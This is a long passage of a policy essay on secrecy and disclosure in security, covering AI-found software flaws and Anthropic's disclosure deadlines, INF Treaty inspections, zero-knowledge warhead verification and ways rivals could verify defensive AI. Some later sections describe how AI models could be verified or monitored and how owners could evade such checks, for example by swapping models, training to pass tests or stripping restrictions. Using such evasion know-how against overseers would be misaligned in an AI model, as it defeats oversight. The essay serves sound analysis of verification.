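Secrecy is also worth less when rivals can search for flaws themselves. Anthropic says different people are finding the same flaw more often, but gives no rate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also jumped from two to more than 1,600 in two months, but Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own entries that turn out to describe the same bug. VulnCheck is therefore mistaken in treating the jump as a sign that outsiders are finding and fixing the flaws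 first.

An intelligence agency that keeps a software flaw secret for its own use now has to consider that a rival's AI models might find it too. Older estimates of how often outsiders rediscover a flaw date from when people did most of the searching. If a rival's models are likely to find the flaw within months, keeping it secret gives the agency a shorter advantage while still leaving its own country exposed.

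The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to disclose a flaw in its own software, but only if the rival can get a copy of that software. A rival can spend months using AI agents to search Windows for flaws, but it can't do that with an air-defense network, which runs on machines the rival doesn't control.

### Why repairs are slow

Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real before it can be fixed. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It also sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which left the checking to people who were often already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to design patches, according to a report reposted on longform.social.

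AI can help write the patch, but someone still has to make sure it doesn't break anything else. Then users have to install it, which takes many companies weeks or months, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos had found.

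Patching in a hurry has its own dangers. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that the rush to patch was causing failures. But they do not trace any of the outages to a particular patch, and the timing could be a coincidence.

Because attackers use so few of the published flaws, a company that rushes to install every patch may do itself more harm than one that tests most of them first. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, took this approach in a June directive that sets deadlines for federal agencies. The deadlines depend on whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether they are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, a federal agency has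 three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

Fixing only the most severe flaws is risky because AI is also good at combining flaws. Rocky Giglio, who runs a security company, warned in Alspach's article that this approach can leave a backlog of lesser bugs for attackers to chain together.

### Shorter deadlines and public reports

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline for maintainers from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws reported on January 1, 2027. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. It argues that the old deadline was based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug, and that neither is still true.

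The argument about rediscovery is sound. If someone else has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw each day, ten times the rate in the earlier example, they have about a 60 percent chance of finding it within 90 days and about a 26 percent chance within 30 days. But the shorter period makes users safer only if maintainers can finish the patch within 30 days.

Anthropic's record suggests that maintainers will often miss the new deadline. When Anthropic announced the change, some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The new policy allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and does not apply to findings that no human has reviewed. These exceptions are sensible, and Anthropic may need to use them generously.

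Madhavapeddy's experience suggests more secrecy while developers write a fix, then a faster release. A reader's comment on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) says Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and blocking attacks on the network before users install the patch. Working in private would have avoided the ten-minute problem, but fewer people would have checked his fix.

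By contrast, Stenberg has asked people to report minor flaws in curl publicly. Since October 26, the project has accepted private reports only for flaws rated high or critical. More than 90 percent of the reports it received in recent years fell below that threshold. Attackers can now read about these flaws before they are fixed, but so can volunteers willing to help, and Stenberg can limit private handling to the few flaws that would do serious damage.

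## Checking one fact about a weapon while hiding the rest

A government that has shown inspectors how its missiles or warheads work cannot quickly redesign them. Arms control negotiators have therefore looked for checks that establish one fact, such as whether a missile is of a banned type, and reveal as little else as possible. Inspectors used such a check at a Soviet factory under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Physicists have since designed a stricter one for nuclear warheads but have so far tried it only on blocks of metal.

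### Why Washington gave up "anywhere, anytime"

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846. Many of these missiles traveled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. American negotiators therefore proposed "anywhere, anytime" inspections of any place where a missile might be. Coe and Vaynman date this proposal to the first round of talks in the early 1980s, but the National Security Archive dates it to March 1987 and adds that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting it.

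Soviet inspectors would then have had the same right in the United States, where they might have learned about stealth technology, radar or manufacturing methods. People in Washington nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

The negotiations had also made such broad access less necessary. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) explains that the United States had asked to inspect suspect sites when each country expected to keep missiles carrying 100 warheads. An inspector who found a missile would then have had to work out whether it was permitted. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to ban them all, so a single missile found after the deadline would prove a violation. American officials then weighed the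 benefits of suspect-site inspections against the risk of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive facilities, and dropped the demand. That risk had mattered less while Moscow was refusing inspectors.

### The factory gate

In October 1987 Soviet officials pointed out that the first stage of the SS-20, a banned missile, looked very much like the first stage of the SS-25, a longer-range missile the Soviet Union could still make. The Votkinsk plant in the Urals had assembled both and shipped them in similar canisters on similar railcars. Inspectors could have told the missiles apart by opening every canister, but they would also have learned more about the SS-25 than Moscow wanted to show.

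The second stages differed in length. An official history, reproduced as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, gives 2.87 meters for the SS-20 and 3.07 meters for the SS-25. An X-ray system called CargoScan could detect this 20-centimeter difference while the missile stayed in its canister.

Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits day and night, but they could not go inside. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and have it opened. Soviet inspectors had matching rights outside a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles.

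Coe and Vaynman credit the United States with devising the sensor, while in the official history Soviet negotiators proposed the scans. Both accounts may be right. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, watching factory gates was an American idea that no longer seemed essential after the total ban, but the Soviets revived it because of the SS-25. American engineers had been working on designs since 1986.

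The scanner was not ready until 1990, and then the two sides argued over it. Soviet officials objected to the X-ray safety procedures and to storing images on magnetic tape, presumably because analysts could study a stored image for years. In March, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and scanning began by the end of the month. The Soviets later complained that the images showed several centimeters more than the treaty allowed.

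#### What the inspectors could miss

Before the scanner worked, inspectors relied on outside measurements and the eight canisters they could open each year. Suppose, hypothetically, that the plant shipped 100 missiles in a year. If one was a disguised SS-20, the inspectors would have had an 8 percent chance of opening its canister. If 20 were, the chance of opening at least one would have been about 84 percent. Random openings were therefore a good deterrent to large-scale cheating, but would probably have missed a single disguised missile.

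Scanning every missile closed most of that gap at Votkinsk, but not elsewhere. The Soviet Union might have hidden SS-20s in a warehouse or assembled them at another plant. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, admitted this in a December 1987 speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and that giving Soviet inspectors that access was not in American interests. A newspaper article in the same file reports that Pentagon officials were arguing over whether the Soviets had more than the 650 SS-20s they had declared.

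Nitze thought the risk was acceptable because the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. The treaty also helped American satellites by requiring the Soviets, on request up to six times a year, to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles outside. Nitze was trying to win Senate votes, but his argument was sound. A few untested missiles would have added little to the thousands of nuclear weapons the Soviet Union was allowed to keep.

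Soviet leaders had their own reason to accept imperfect checks. The treaty removed American missiles they considered especially threatening, which could reach the Soviet Union within minutes. In return, they had to reveal little more about the SS-25 than its outer dimensions.

### Sealed devices for warheads

The INF Treaty required the destruction of missiles but not of their nuclear warheads. Each country could remove the nuclear device first, partly because American officials thought it would be very hard to verify that a warhead had been destroyed. Other treaties avoided this problem by counting things that are easier to see, such as missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that covered stored warheads would need a way to tell a real warhead from a fake in an identical container, because otherwise a country could dismantle fakes and keep the real ones.

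Radiation measurements can identify a warhead, but they also reveal how it is built. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes the usual solution, called an information barrier. A sealed device takes the secret measurements, analyzes them and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

The host, the country that owns the warhead, has to be sure that the device will not leak the measurements, while the inspector has to be sure that the light depends on them. The device will probably stay with the host between inspections, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it, for example by adding a hidden switch that turns the light green. If the inspector keeps it, the host may worry about a hidden memory chip or transmitter. After a suspicious result, the inspector would want to take the device apart, but by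 then it might contain the secrets it was built to protect.

Inspectors also have to decide what a passing result should mean. One approach is to check a few agreed properties, or attributes. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a system that would confirm that an object contained plutonium of a suitable composition and more than a minimum mass. But a host that knows the minimum could hold back some of the plutonium and still pass. If the minimum were 2 kilograms and a warhead contained 4, the host could present half the plutonium and keep the rest.

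The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This makes fakes much easier to catch, but the device has to take a more detailed measurement, which contains more secret information.

### A comparison without a secret measurement

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the secret data. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one person uses it to convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

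An example with marbles shows how to check one fact while hiding the rest. Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two buckets of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If each bucket held 437 marbles and each bag 60, he finds 497 in both. He now knows that the bags match, but not whether they held 60 marbles or 97. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, she would have had only a one in ten chance that Bob would leave that pair unchecked.

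Warhead inspections use neutrons instead of marbles. The inspector places detectors behind the object and sends a beam of neutrons through it. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons, so the neutrons that get through form a picture of the inside, which the inspector must never see.

Researchers later tested a version that uses bubble detectors, which have no electronics to rig or bug. Each detector is a tube of gel filled with tiny droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain and add up over several exposures, so the host can secretly "preload" a detector with bubbles before the inspection.

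The host preloads each detector with just enough bubbles to hide the picture. In this example, an unobstructed beam would produce 1,000 bubbles in each of three detectors. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded by the host | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Added behind the reference warhead | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| **Total for a matching warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
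| Added behind a fake | 500 | 600 | 450 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,200** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

A matching warhead gives the same result the inspector would see with no warhead present. The counts vary randomly around 1,000, typically by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the 200 extra bubbles behind the fake are far too many to be due to chance.

The random variation in the count must not reveal anything either. If the host could put exactly 700 bubbles in the left detector every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, typically by about 17. After enough tests, the inspector could calculate the 300 from that variation. Preloading with neutrons prevents this because the 700 vary too, so the total typically varies by about 32 whatever the warhead looks like.

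#### Keeping the host honest

The host could still preload a set of detectors to suit a fake. In the example, 500 bubbles in the left detector would bring the fake's total to 1,000. The procedure described by Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, makes this risky:

1. The host makes a batch of detectors. The inspector chooses some for the inspection and can take the others home to test.
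2. The host privately preloads one set of detectors for each object, including the reference warhead, and repeats this for each angle and neutron energy the inspector might request.
3. The inspector picks an angle and an energy, then randomly decides which set to use with which object.
4. The two sides expose the objects to the beam, and each checks its strength with its own instrument.
5. They count the bubbles and apply a statistical test they agreed on beforehand.

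If the inspector swaps the sets in step 3, the fake gives 1,200 bubbles on the left and the reference gives 800. With one fake and one reference, the host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 percent chance of escaping it in all five. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 percent. Cheating also puts the host's own secrets at risk, because totals that differ from 1,000 contain clues about what is inside the objects.

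The test works only if the reference is a real warhead. If it is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a missile in active service that the inspector has chosen. This makes sense because a country is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on, but the inspector must then track that warhead to make sure nobody swaps it.

#### The laboratory test

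Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, with two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel instead of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminum hood and placed seven bubble detectors in a row behind them. They exposed each arrangement ten times and expected a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector if the cubes matched the reference.

| Arrangement of cubes | Chance that a matching object would differ this much |
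|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 1.3% |

The matching object passed easily, and three of the four fakes failed by a wide margin. The two sides have to agree on the statistical test in advance because the verdict on the last fake depended on the threshold. A rule that rejected any result a genuine object would produce less than 5 percent of the time would have caught it, but would also have rejected one in twenty genuine objects. A 1 percent rule would have let the fake through. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeating the test in such cases.

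The experiment showed that the principle works, though a usable inspection system is still some way off. It used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy. It also did not quite achieve zero knowledge. The host has to measure the reference before preloading the detectors, and any error in that measurement carries over into the preloads. Over many inspections, this error could reveal something about the design unless the host measures the reference long enough to make it negligible.

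Warheads of the same type may also differ slightly. A test sensitive enough to catch a well-made fake might reject some genuine warheads, which would leak information about an honest host. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) uses computer simulations to show that slower neutrons could also support a zero-knowledge test, and it lists this variation among the problems still to be studied.

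Some recent proposals describe checks that need less cooperation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026 with no option for renewal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing visits with "cooperative technical means", which resemble the open garage roofs of the INF Treaty. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) consider how verification could work with no treaty, starting with a limit on missiles in silos.

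### What would work for a defense

These methods can check some facts about a defense. The faster interceptor that worried Russia in 2012 had a wider upper stage than earlier versions. If the United States had agreed not to build it, a scanner at the factory gate could have checked the width of each departing interceptor without revealing its speed. A zero-knowledge test might show that every interceptor matched a reference model, but the two countries would first have to agree that the reference model was slow enough.

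Capacity is harder to check safely, because even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a weakness. Suppose a rival knows that a defense can stop between 1 and 128 missiles, and is allowed to ask a sealed device whether the defense can stop more than a given number. The rival can find the exact figure with seven questions by halving the range each time. The defender would have to allow only one question, about a limit loose enough that the answer would not help a smaller enemy.

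Measuring the equipment cannot show whether a defense would hold, because that depends on what an attacker does. Whether a warhead matches a reference doesn't depend on anyone's later actions, but an interceptor that can pick out today's decoys may fail against a new one, even if it matches its own reference perfectly. Similarly, a cryptographic check might prove that an AI system is the version a government declared, but not that it would stop an attack nobody has tried yet.

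A check that satisfied a rival could also go out of date, as American assurances about the interceptors in Europe did. The INF Treaty had less of this problem because it banned the missiles outright, so inspectors did not have to judge how well they worked.

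## Partial and aggregate disclosure about defensive AI

Inspectors could use those checks on one missile or warhead at a time. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has a much broader proposal, in which rival countries would build defenses on a huge scale, with AI doing most of the design and production. Each country would disclose enough to prove that its systems could not attack the others, but hide whatever might help someone get past its defenses.

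In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler argues that no country in an AI arms race can predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop or how a war would go if both sides' AI kept adapting. *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) puts illustrative numbers on a country's choice between seeking secure defenses and seeking dominance.

| | Rival seeks secure defenses | Rival seeks dominance |
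|---|---|---|
| **Country seeks secure defenses** | Both gain 95 | Country loses 100, rival gains 100 |
| **Country seeks dominance** | Country gains 100, rival loses 100 | Each may end up anywhere from −100 to 100 |

On these numbers, a country offered a guaranteed payoff of 95 should join an all-or-nothing race only if it is more than 97.5 percent sure of winning. The guarantee depends on secure defenses being possible, and Drexler acknowledges that people generally think they are not. Disclosure matters because a country gets the worst payoff if it builds only defenses while its rival prepares to attack, so it needs to know what the rival is building.

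Drexler thinks AI could make secure defenses possible through quantity. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) describes the goal as "verifiably defensive systems at scales that make offense pointless". One side can have far more of a technology than the other, though debates about whether it favors attack or defense usually assume that both have similar amounts. If it takes three defending drones to stop one attacking drone, a defender with 30,000 can still beat an attacker with 1,000. But the attacker could use AI to build more drones too, so the plan needs a limit on attacking weapons that both countries can check.

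A footnote in *Coercive Cooperation* adds that uncertainty is sometimes stabilizing, and that the counterpart to showing selected facts is "tailored opacity". A country would choose what to hide as carefully as what to show. Drexler does not say which facts to hide, and the choice is hard because the same uncertainty can deter one country and alarm another. For example, not knowing an interceptor's exact speed would have discouraged a cautious Iranian engineer, but it worried Russian generals.

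### Deciding who learns what

For disclosure, Drexler relies on structured transparency, a term he suggested. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) explain that a system has this quality to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

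Ordinary ways of sharing information make such rules hard to enforce. Once a rival has a copy of a test report, the owner can't control what happens to it. It is also hard to share one fact without revealing others. A driver's license proves the holder's age but also shows an address, and a video of a drone hitting its target would also show how the drone maneuvers. A trusted third party could review everything and pass on only the relevant fact, but someone would then have to check that the third party doesn't misuse or leak the rest.

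Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. The last column applies them to a test of defensive AI, meaning AI that finds attacks, blocks them or repairs the damage.

| Part | What it requires | In a test of defensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information cannot read it | The test computer's operators see neither the model nor the attacks |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backward from the result to the hidden information | The score does not show which attacks got through |
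| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The model in the test is the one that guards the country |
| Output verification | The processing was correct | The score really comes from the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Neither country can order another test without the other's consent |

Output privacy is the hardest of these to get right for a defense. Even if a computer keeps the model secret, it could publish a list of attacks that beat the model, which is all an attacker would need.

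In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler lists practical tools for limiting disclosure, including caps on how many questions a rival may ask, filters that block certain questions, delays before release, and permissions that require several parties' approval. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union used similar limits when they allowed surveillance flights with restricted cameras and left missile silos visible to satellites. But those arrangements mostly revealed offensive weapons, and a rival could count missiles in their silos without learning how to get past any defense.

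### Ten sites and one average

An average can hide which sites are weak. For example, a country might use AI to guard ten power stations against drones. If eight stop 95 percent of attacks and the other two stop only 20 percent, the average is (8 × 95 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10, or 80 percent.

| What the attacker knows | Chance that a single attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Only the average | 20% |
| The average, and whether each of three sites is strong or weak | 55% |
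| The figure for every site | 80% |

An attacker who knows only the average has to pick a site at random. With itemized figures, the attacker can choose a weak site and is four times as likely to succeed.

In the middle row, the attacker can probe three sites first, perhaps by flying a cheap drone near each one to see how the defense reacts. The chance that all three are strong is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 percent, so the attacker finds a weak site 53 percent of the time. An attacker who finds none can still try one of the other seven sites, with a 26 percent chance of success. Publishing only an average therefore offers little protection if probing is cheap and the defender cannot detect it.

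Averages can also give away individual figures when a country publishes more than one. Suppose a second report leaves out one of the weak sites, perhaps because it is closed for repairs. The average for the other nine is 86.7 percent. A rival can multiply each average by the number of sites and subtract:

10 × 80 − 9 × 86.7 ≈ 20

The rival now knows that the missing site stops only 20 percent of attacks. Neither report included that figure, and each would have been fairly safe to publish alone.

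Rounding gives only partial protection. If the country rounds both averages to the nearest 5 percent, it publishes 80 and 85. The rival can no longer calculate the missing figure exactly, but can tell that it is no higher than 82.5 percent, so the site is not one of the strong ones.

A stronger protection is to add a random error before publishing. Trask and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a set of methods that strictly limit what anyone can learn about one entry from a published result. The error has to be large enough to hide the biggest change a single entry could cause. With ten sites, one site can move the average by up to 10 points, so at a fairly typical setting the published figure would be off by about 10 points. With 1,000 sites, the same protection would add an error of only about a tenth of a point. Differential privacy would therefore suit a large network of sensors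 or computers much better than ten power stations. The country would also have to limit the number of reports, because a rival who saw many of them could average out the errors.

### Ways to disclose less

An average is only one way to disclose part of the truth about a defense.

| Disclosure | What the rival learns | What may leak | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, average or range | Roughly how well the defense works overall | A single site's figure, if reports overlap | Governments publish such figures for other weapons |
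| Score on an agreed test | How one system did against chosen attacks | Which attacks work, if the rival can repeat the test | Prototypes exist for ordinary AI models |
| Third party's verdict | Whether the system meets a standard | Anything the inspectors pass on | In use for nuclear plants, with a limited version for AI companies |
| Cryptographic proof | That a hidden model has a stated property | Whatever the property itself gives away | Works for some models, often slowly |
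| Release after repair | How good the defense used to be | Flaws that remain elsewhere | Routine for software flaws |

No rival governments are known to have used any of these to reassure each other about defensive AI, the purpose Drexler has in mind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for trying, but says that persuading every advanced military power to open up its AI systems currently looks like "an insurmountable hurdle".

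#### An agreed test

A test could give a rival more confidence than an average that the country calculated itself. It might work like this:

1. The countries agree on the kinds of attack to include, and each contributes examples without showing them to the other.
2. The owner puts its encrypted model into a sealed computer, and both countries add their encrypted attacks.
3. The computer picks attacks at random and runs the model against them.
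4. It releases one score, with a digital signature that identifies the model and the test, and erases everything else.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tests in which each side learns only the result, and mentions a prototype on existing secure hardware. The questions need to stay secret because an owner who knew them could train its model to pass. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) similarly describes safety tests that run inside a protected part of a processor, where outsiders can confirm which model was tested.

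Both countries would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two security chips, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other's chip. Both would still have to trust the case around the chips, which Aarne and Petrie suggest could be several nested cases made by different blocs.

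A perfectly sealed computer can still leak a gap if the rival writes the test. A rival could submit 1,000 versions of a single trick and learn from a score of 20 percent that the trick usually works. Mixing in other attacks helps only if the rival cannot run a second test. Suppose a defense stops 95 percent of ordinary attacks and 20 percent of those using the trick. If one attack in ten uses the trick, the score is 87.5 percent. A second test without the trick gives 95 percent, and the rival can do the same subtraction as with the power stations. Drexler's limit on the number of questions is therefore essential.

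#### Someone else's verdict

AI companies have already let outsiders examine sensitive information, but the experience was not encouraging. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an evaluator at METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, describes an inquiry that involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify every question in advance. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss all the information. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the staff whether they know of any unlocked doors.

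These companies had agreed to help, and a government would probably be stricter with a rival's inspectors. Limiting inspectors' questions protects a defense, because they are less likely to learn of a gap they cannot ask about, but it also makes their verdict less convincing.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest using AI inspectors, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". An AI could read code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the rules. Human inspectors are less suitable because they might notice secrets and let them slip. The two countries could also erase an AI inspector afterward so that it remembered nothing. But the facility's owner might try to fool it, and the countries would have to agree on who built it. Drexler responds to such worries by arguing that no single AI has to be trustworthy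 if several different ones compete and check each other's work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that physical inspections of data centers can often replace technical checks that are not ready. But inspecting a defense may also reveal its weaknesses to rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors checking how much computing power a data center has might also learn what security systems protect it.

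#### Proof without inspectors

A zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the warhead tests, can also show that a hidden AI model produced a certain result. The owner first publishes a short code calculated from the model, which commits the owner to that model without revealing it. The owner then runs the model and produces a proof that the model matching the code gave that result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) adapts this to test scores, so an auditor can confirm that a hidden model reaches a claimed score on a given set of examples.

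The proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They report that another, zkLLMPoT, takes 131 seconds on a model of the same size, but with a shorter text and only for the parts of the calculation it covers. At that speed, 1,000 test examples would take about 36 hours, which is fast enough for a yearly report but too slow for checking a drone's decisions in flight.

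Faster methods are appearing. Xia and colleagues list a system whose maker reports proving 53 tokens (pieces of text) per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter kind of check that cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. Speed may therefore not be the main obstacle for long.

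It will remain difficult to prove that the tested model is the one guarding the country, because an owner could prove a fact about one model and install another. The disclosed property can also be a weakness itself, such as a limit on how many missiles the defense can handle.

#### Waiting until after the repair

Drexler's list of tools includes delaying the release of information that would be useful in a battle. In the ten-site example, the country could repair the two weak sites and then publish the old figures. If all ten sites now stop 95 percent of attacks, the rival can no longer use the old figures to choose a target. The country could also publish a hash of the figures at the start, as Anthropic does with its reports of software flaws, so that the rival could later confirm that the figures were unchanged.

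Publishing the details after repairs would show that the country had reported honestly, but the rival would have to wait for them. The wait might be only a few months for software, but if repairs to a physical defense take five years, the rival will be reading about a system that no longer exists. If a country normally publishes after one year, a rival may also guess from a late report that the repairs are late. A fixed schedule would avoid this, but it would sometimes force the country to disclose a gap that is still open.

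### Plan A opens the research

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends nearly the opposite. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, asks the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research, Semafor reported. A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, calls for "total research transparency", which would make almost all of the leading projects' algorithms, code and experiments public at once.

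Model weights (a model's learned parameters), some training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret, in a database that no person could read directly. Anyone could pay to run experiments on unfinished models, but nobody could take the weights away. The supplement compares this arrangement with two more secretive ones and gives rough guesses of how much progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders.

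| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site, who send out redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | People inside the site, who may not leave or send information out | About 14% |

The AI Futures Project says it has no special expertise in security, so the exact percentages mean little. The comparison is still useful because the guess for filtered transparency is so high. Researchers would carry ideas out in their heads even if the auditors redacted their reports carefully, and a gap in a defense may be even easier to remember than an algorithm.

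Plan A would also limit the data leaving each research site to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need more than eleven days to steal a one-terabyte model, but only a fraction of a second to send out a one-page description of how to fool an air-defense system.

The AI Futures Project accepts these leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. It argues that if only officials and AI companies can see the evidence, they may make poor decisions that nobody else can correct. Public records of training would also make it much harder to build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would benefit a country that bought its defenses from abroad.

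Openness about research could still expose defenses. If a country built its air defenses on one of these models, an attacker could pay to experiment on the same model until something fooled it. Plan A would show rivals how a model was made, while Drexler's approach would show them only selected facts about what it can do. A country could combine the two by opening its general AI research but keeping secret how it adapted a model for defense. The adapted model might still have flaws from the original, however.

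Even supporters of total openness doubt that governments will accept it. The AI Futures Project expects opposition from leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. The METR evaluator, who would welcome the plan, thinks the likely result is a more limited system of outside audits, partly because total openness would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

### Reassuring a rival that fears one capability

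An average score may hide a defender's weaknesses and still not reassure anyone. For example, a defensive system might be tested on whether it could also attack ten different targets. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time against nine of them and 95 percent of the time against the rival's power grid, its average is 14 percent, which looks harmless.

Disclosing the highest result, or proving that every result is below an agreed limit, would be better. This works best when attack and defense need different abilities. An interceptor that cannot reach the rival's territory is reassuring however capable its software is, and it may still protect its own side well. In software, the two abilities are much more similar. A model that can find flaws in its own country's programs can probably find them in a rival's, so proving that it is bad at attack would also suggest that it is bad at defense.

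Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if a country proves a model scores below a limit on some test, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger people were worried about. The rival also has to know whether the country has other, undeclared systems, which is why Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones.

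*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to this problem and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and both will be in use almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe gave the same reasons for other technologies.

Part of Drexler's answer is that a country that sees the benefits of mutual defense should push a reluctant rival toward it. He thinks a rival who understands the offer and still refuses may be revealing hostile intentions. Britain's refusal of inspectors in 1932 is a reason to be careful with that inference, because its ministers were hiding empty depots rather than a plan to attack.

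### After the check

A defensive AI may also change after passing a test. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that an owner can make a model more capable without building a new one, such as by giving it more time to reason or connecting it to new tools. Further training can remove its built-in restrictions. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring AI in use, checking claims about it and enforcing rules. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that was running the AI itself. This problem would usually apply to defensive AI, because the country making the promise would also control the system.

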